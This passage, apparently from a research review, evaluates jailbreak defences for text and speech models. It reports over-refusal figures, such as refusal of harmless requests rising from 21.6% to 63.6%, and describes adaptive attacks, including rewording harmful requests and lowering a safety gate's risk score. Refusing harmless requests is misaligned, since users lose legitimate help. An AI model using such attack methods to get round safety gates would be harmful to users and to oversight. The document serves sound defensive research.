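CAST caused much less over-refusal than AST, which fits the AEGIS ablation. But here the condition also led CAST to miss more harmful requests.

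On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the model's refusal rate on harmless neighbours rose by 26.3 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the defence had no side effects.

The same thing happened with speech in the SARSteer study. When Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio a defensive prompt adapted from work on images, the model's score on a general audio benchmark fell only from 7.43 to 7.31 out of 10, but its refusal rate on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones rose from 21.6% to 63.6%. Djanibekov and colleagues tested SPIRIT only on general questions, transcription and emotion recognition, so its usefulness score of 6.80 doesn't rule out this kind of over-refusal.

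### What would a fair test need?

A fair test of the map would compare the marked parts of the model with random parts of equal size. Size should be measured by the total change in activations for SPIRIT, and by the number of layers with newly trained adapters for AEGIS. For a steering direction, a random vector of the same length is too weak a control. Directions fitted to the difference between two groups of harmless requests, as in Foo and Lee's experiments, would be a stronger one. The strength of each intervention should also stay fixed, because increasing it until the model refuses would make a poor location look as good as a better one.

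Tests of a defence should let the attacker adapt to it. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that SPIRIT withstands an attacker with full access to the model, but they describe optimising the noise only against the undefended model. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker facing AEGIS would try to lower the gate's risk score as well as elicit a harmful reply.

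Lin and colleagues tested SARSteer against what they call adaptive attacks. In one, another language model reworded harmful requests before a speech synthesiser read them aloud. On Kimi-Audio, the attack succeeded for 58% of 50 requests without a defence and 10% with SARSteer. It is unclear from their description whether the rewording used replies from the steered model, as an adaptive attack would.

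On Qwen2-Audio, SARSteer also lowered the attack success rate of optimised noise from 24.4% to 6.0%. But without a defence, the model gave harmful replies to 51.6% of the clean recordings, so the noise had made it safer. Random noise had a similar effect, with a rate of 27.2%. Because the attack worked less well than plain speech, this test can't show whether SARSteer is robust.

Researchers should also compare defences at the same rate of over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero. They could adjust the steering strength or the gate's threshold until each defence refuses, say, 40% of the same harmless requests, then compare their unsafe rates.

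Those harmless requests should match the attacks in voice, language, distortion and number of speakers. Liao and colleagues measured over-refusal only on single requests read by a speech synthesiser, so a gate that had learned to flag conversations would do well on that test and still block harmless conversations.
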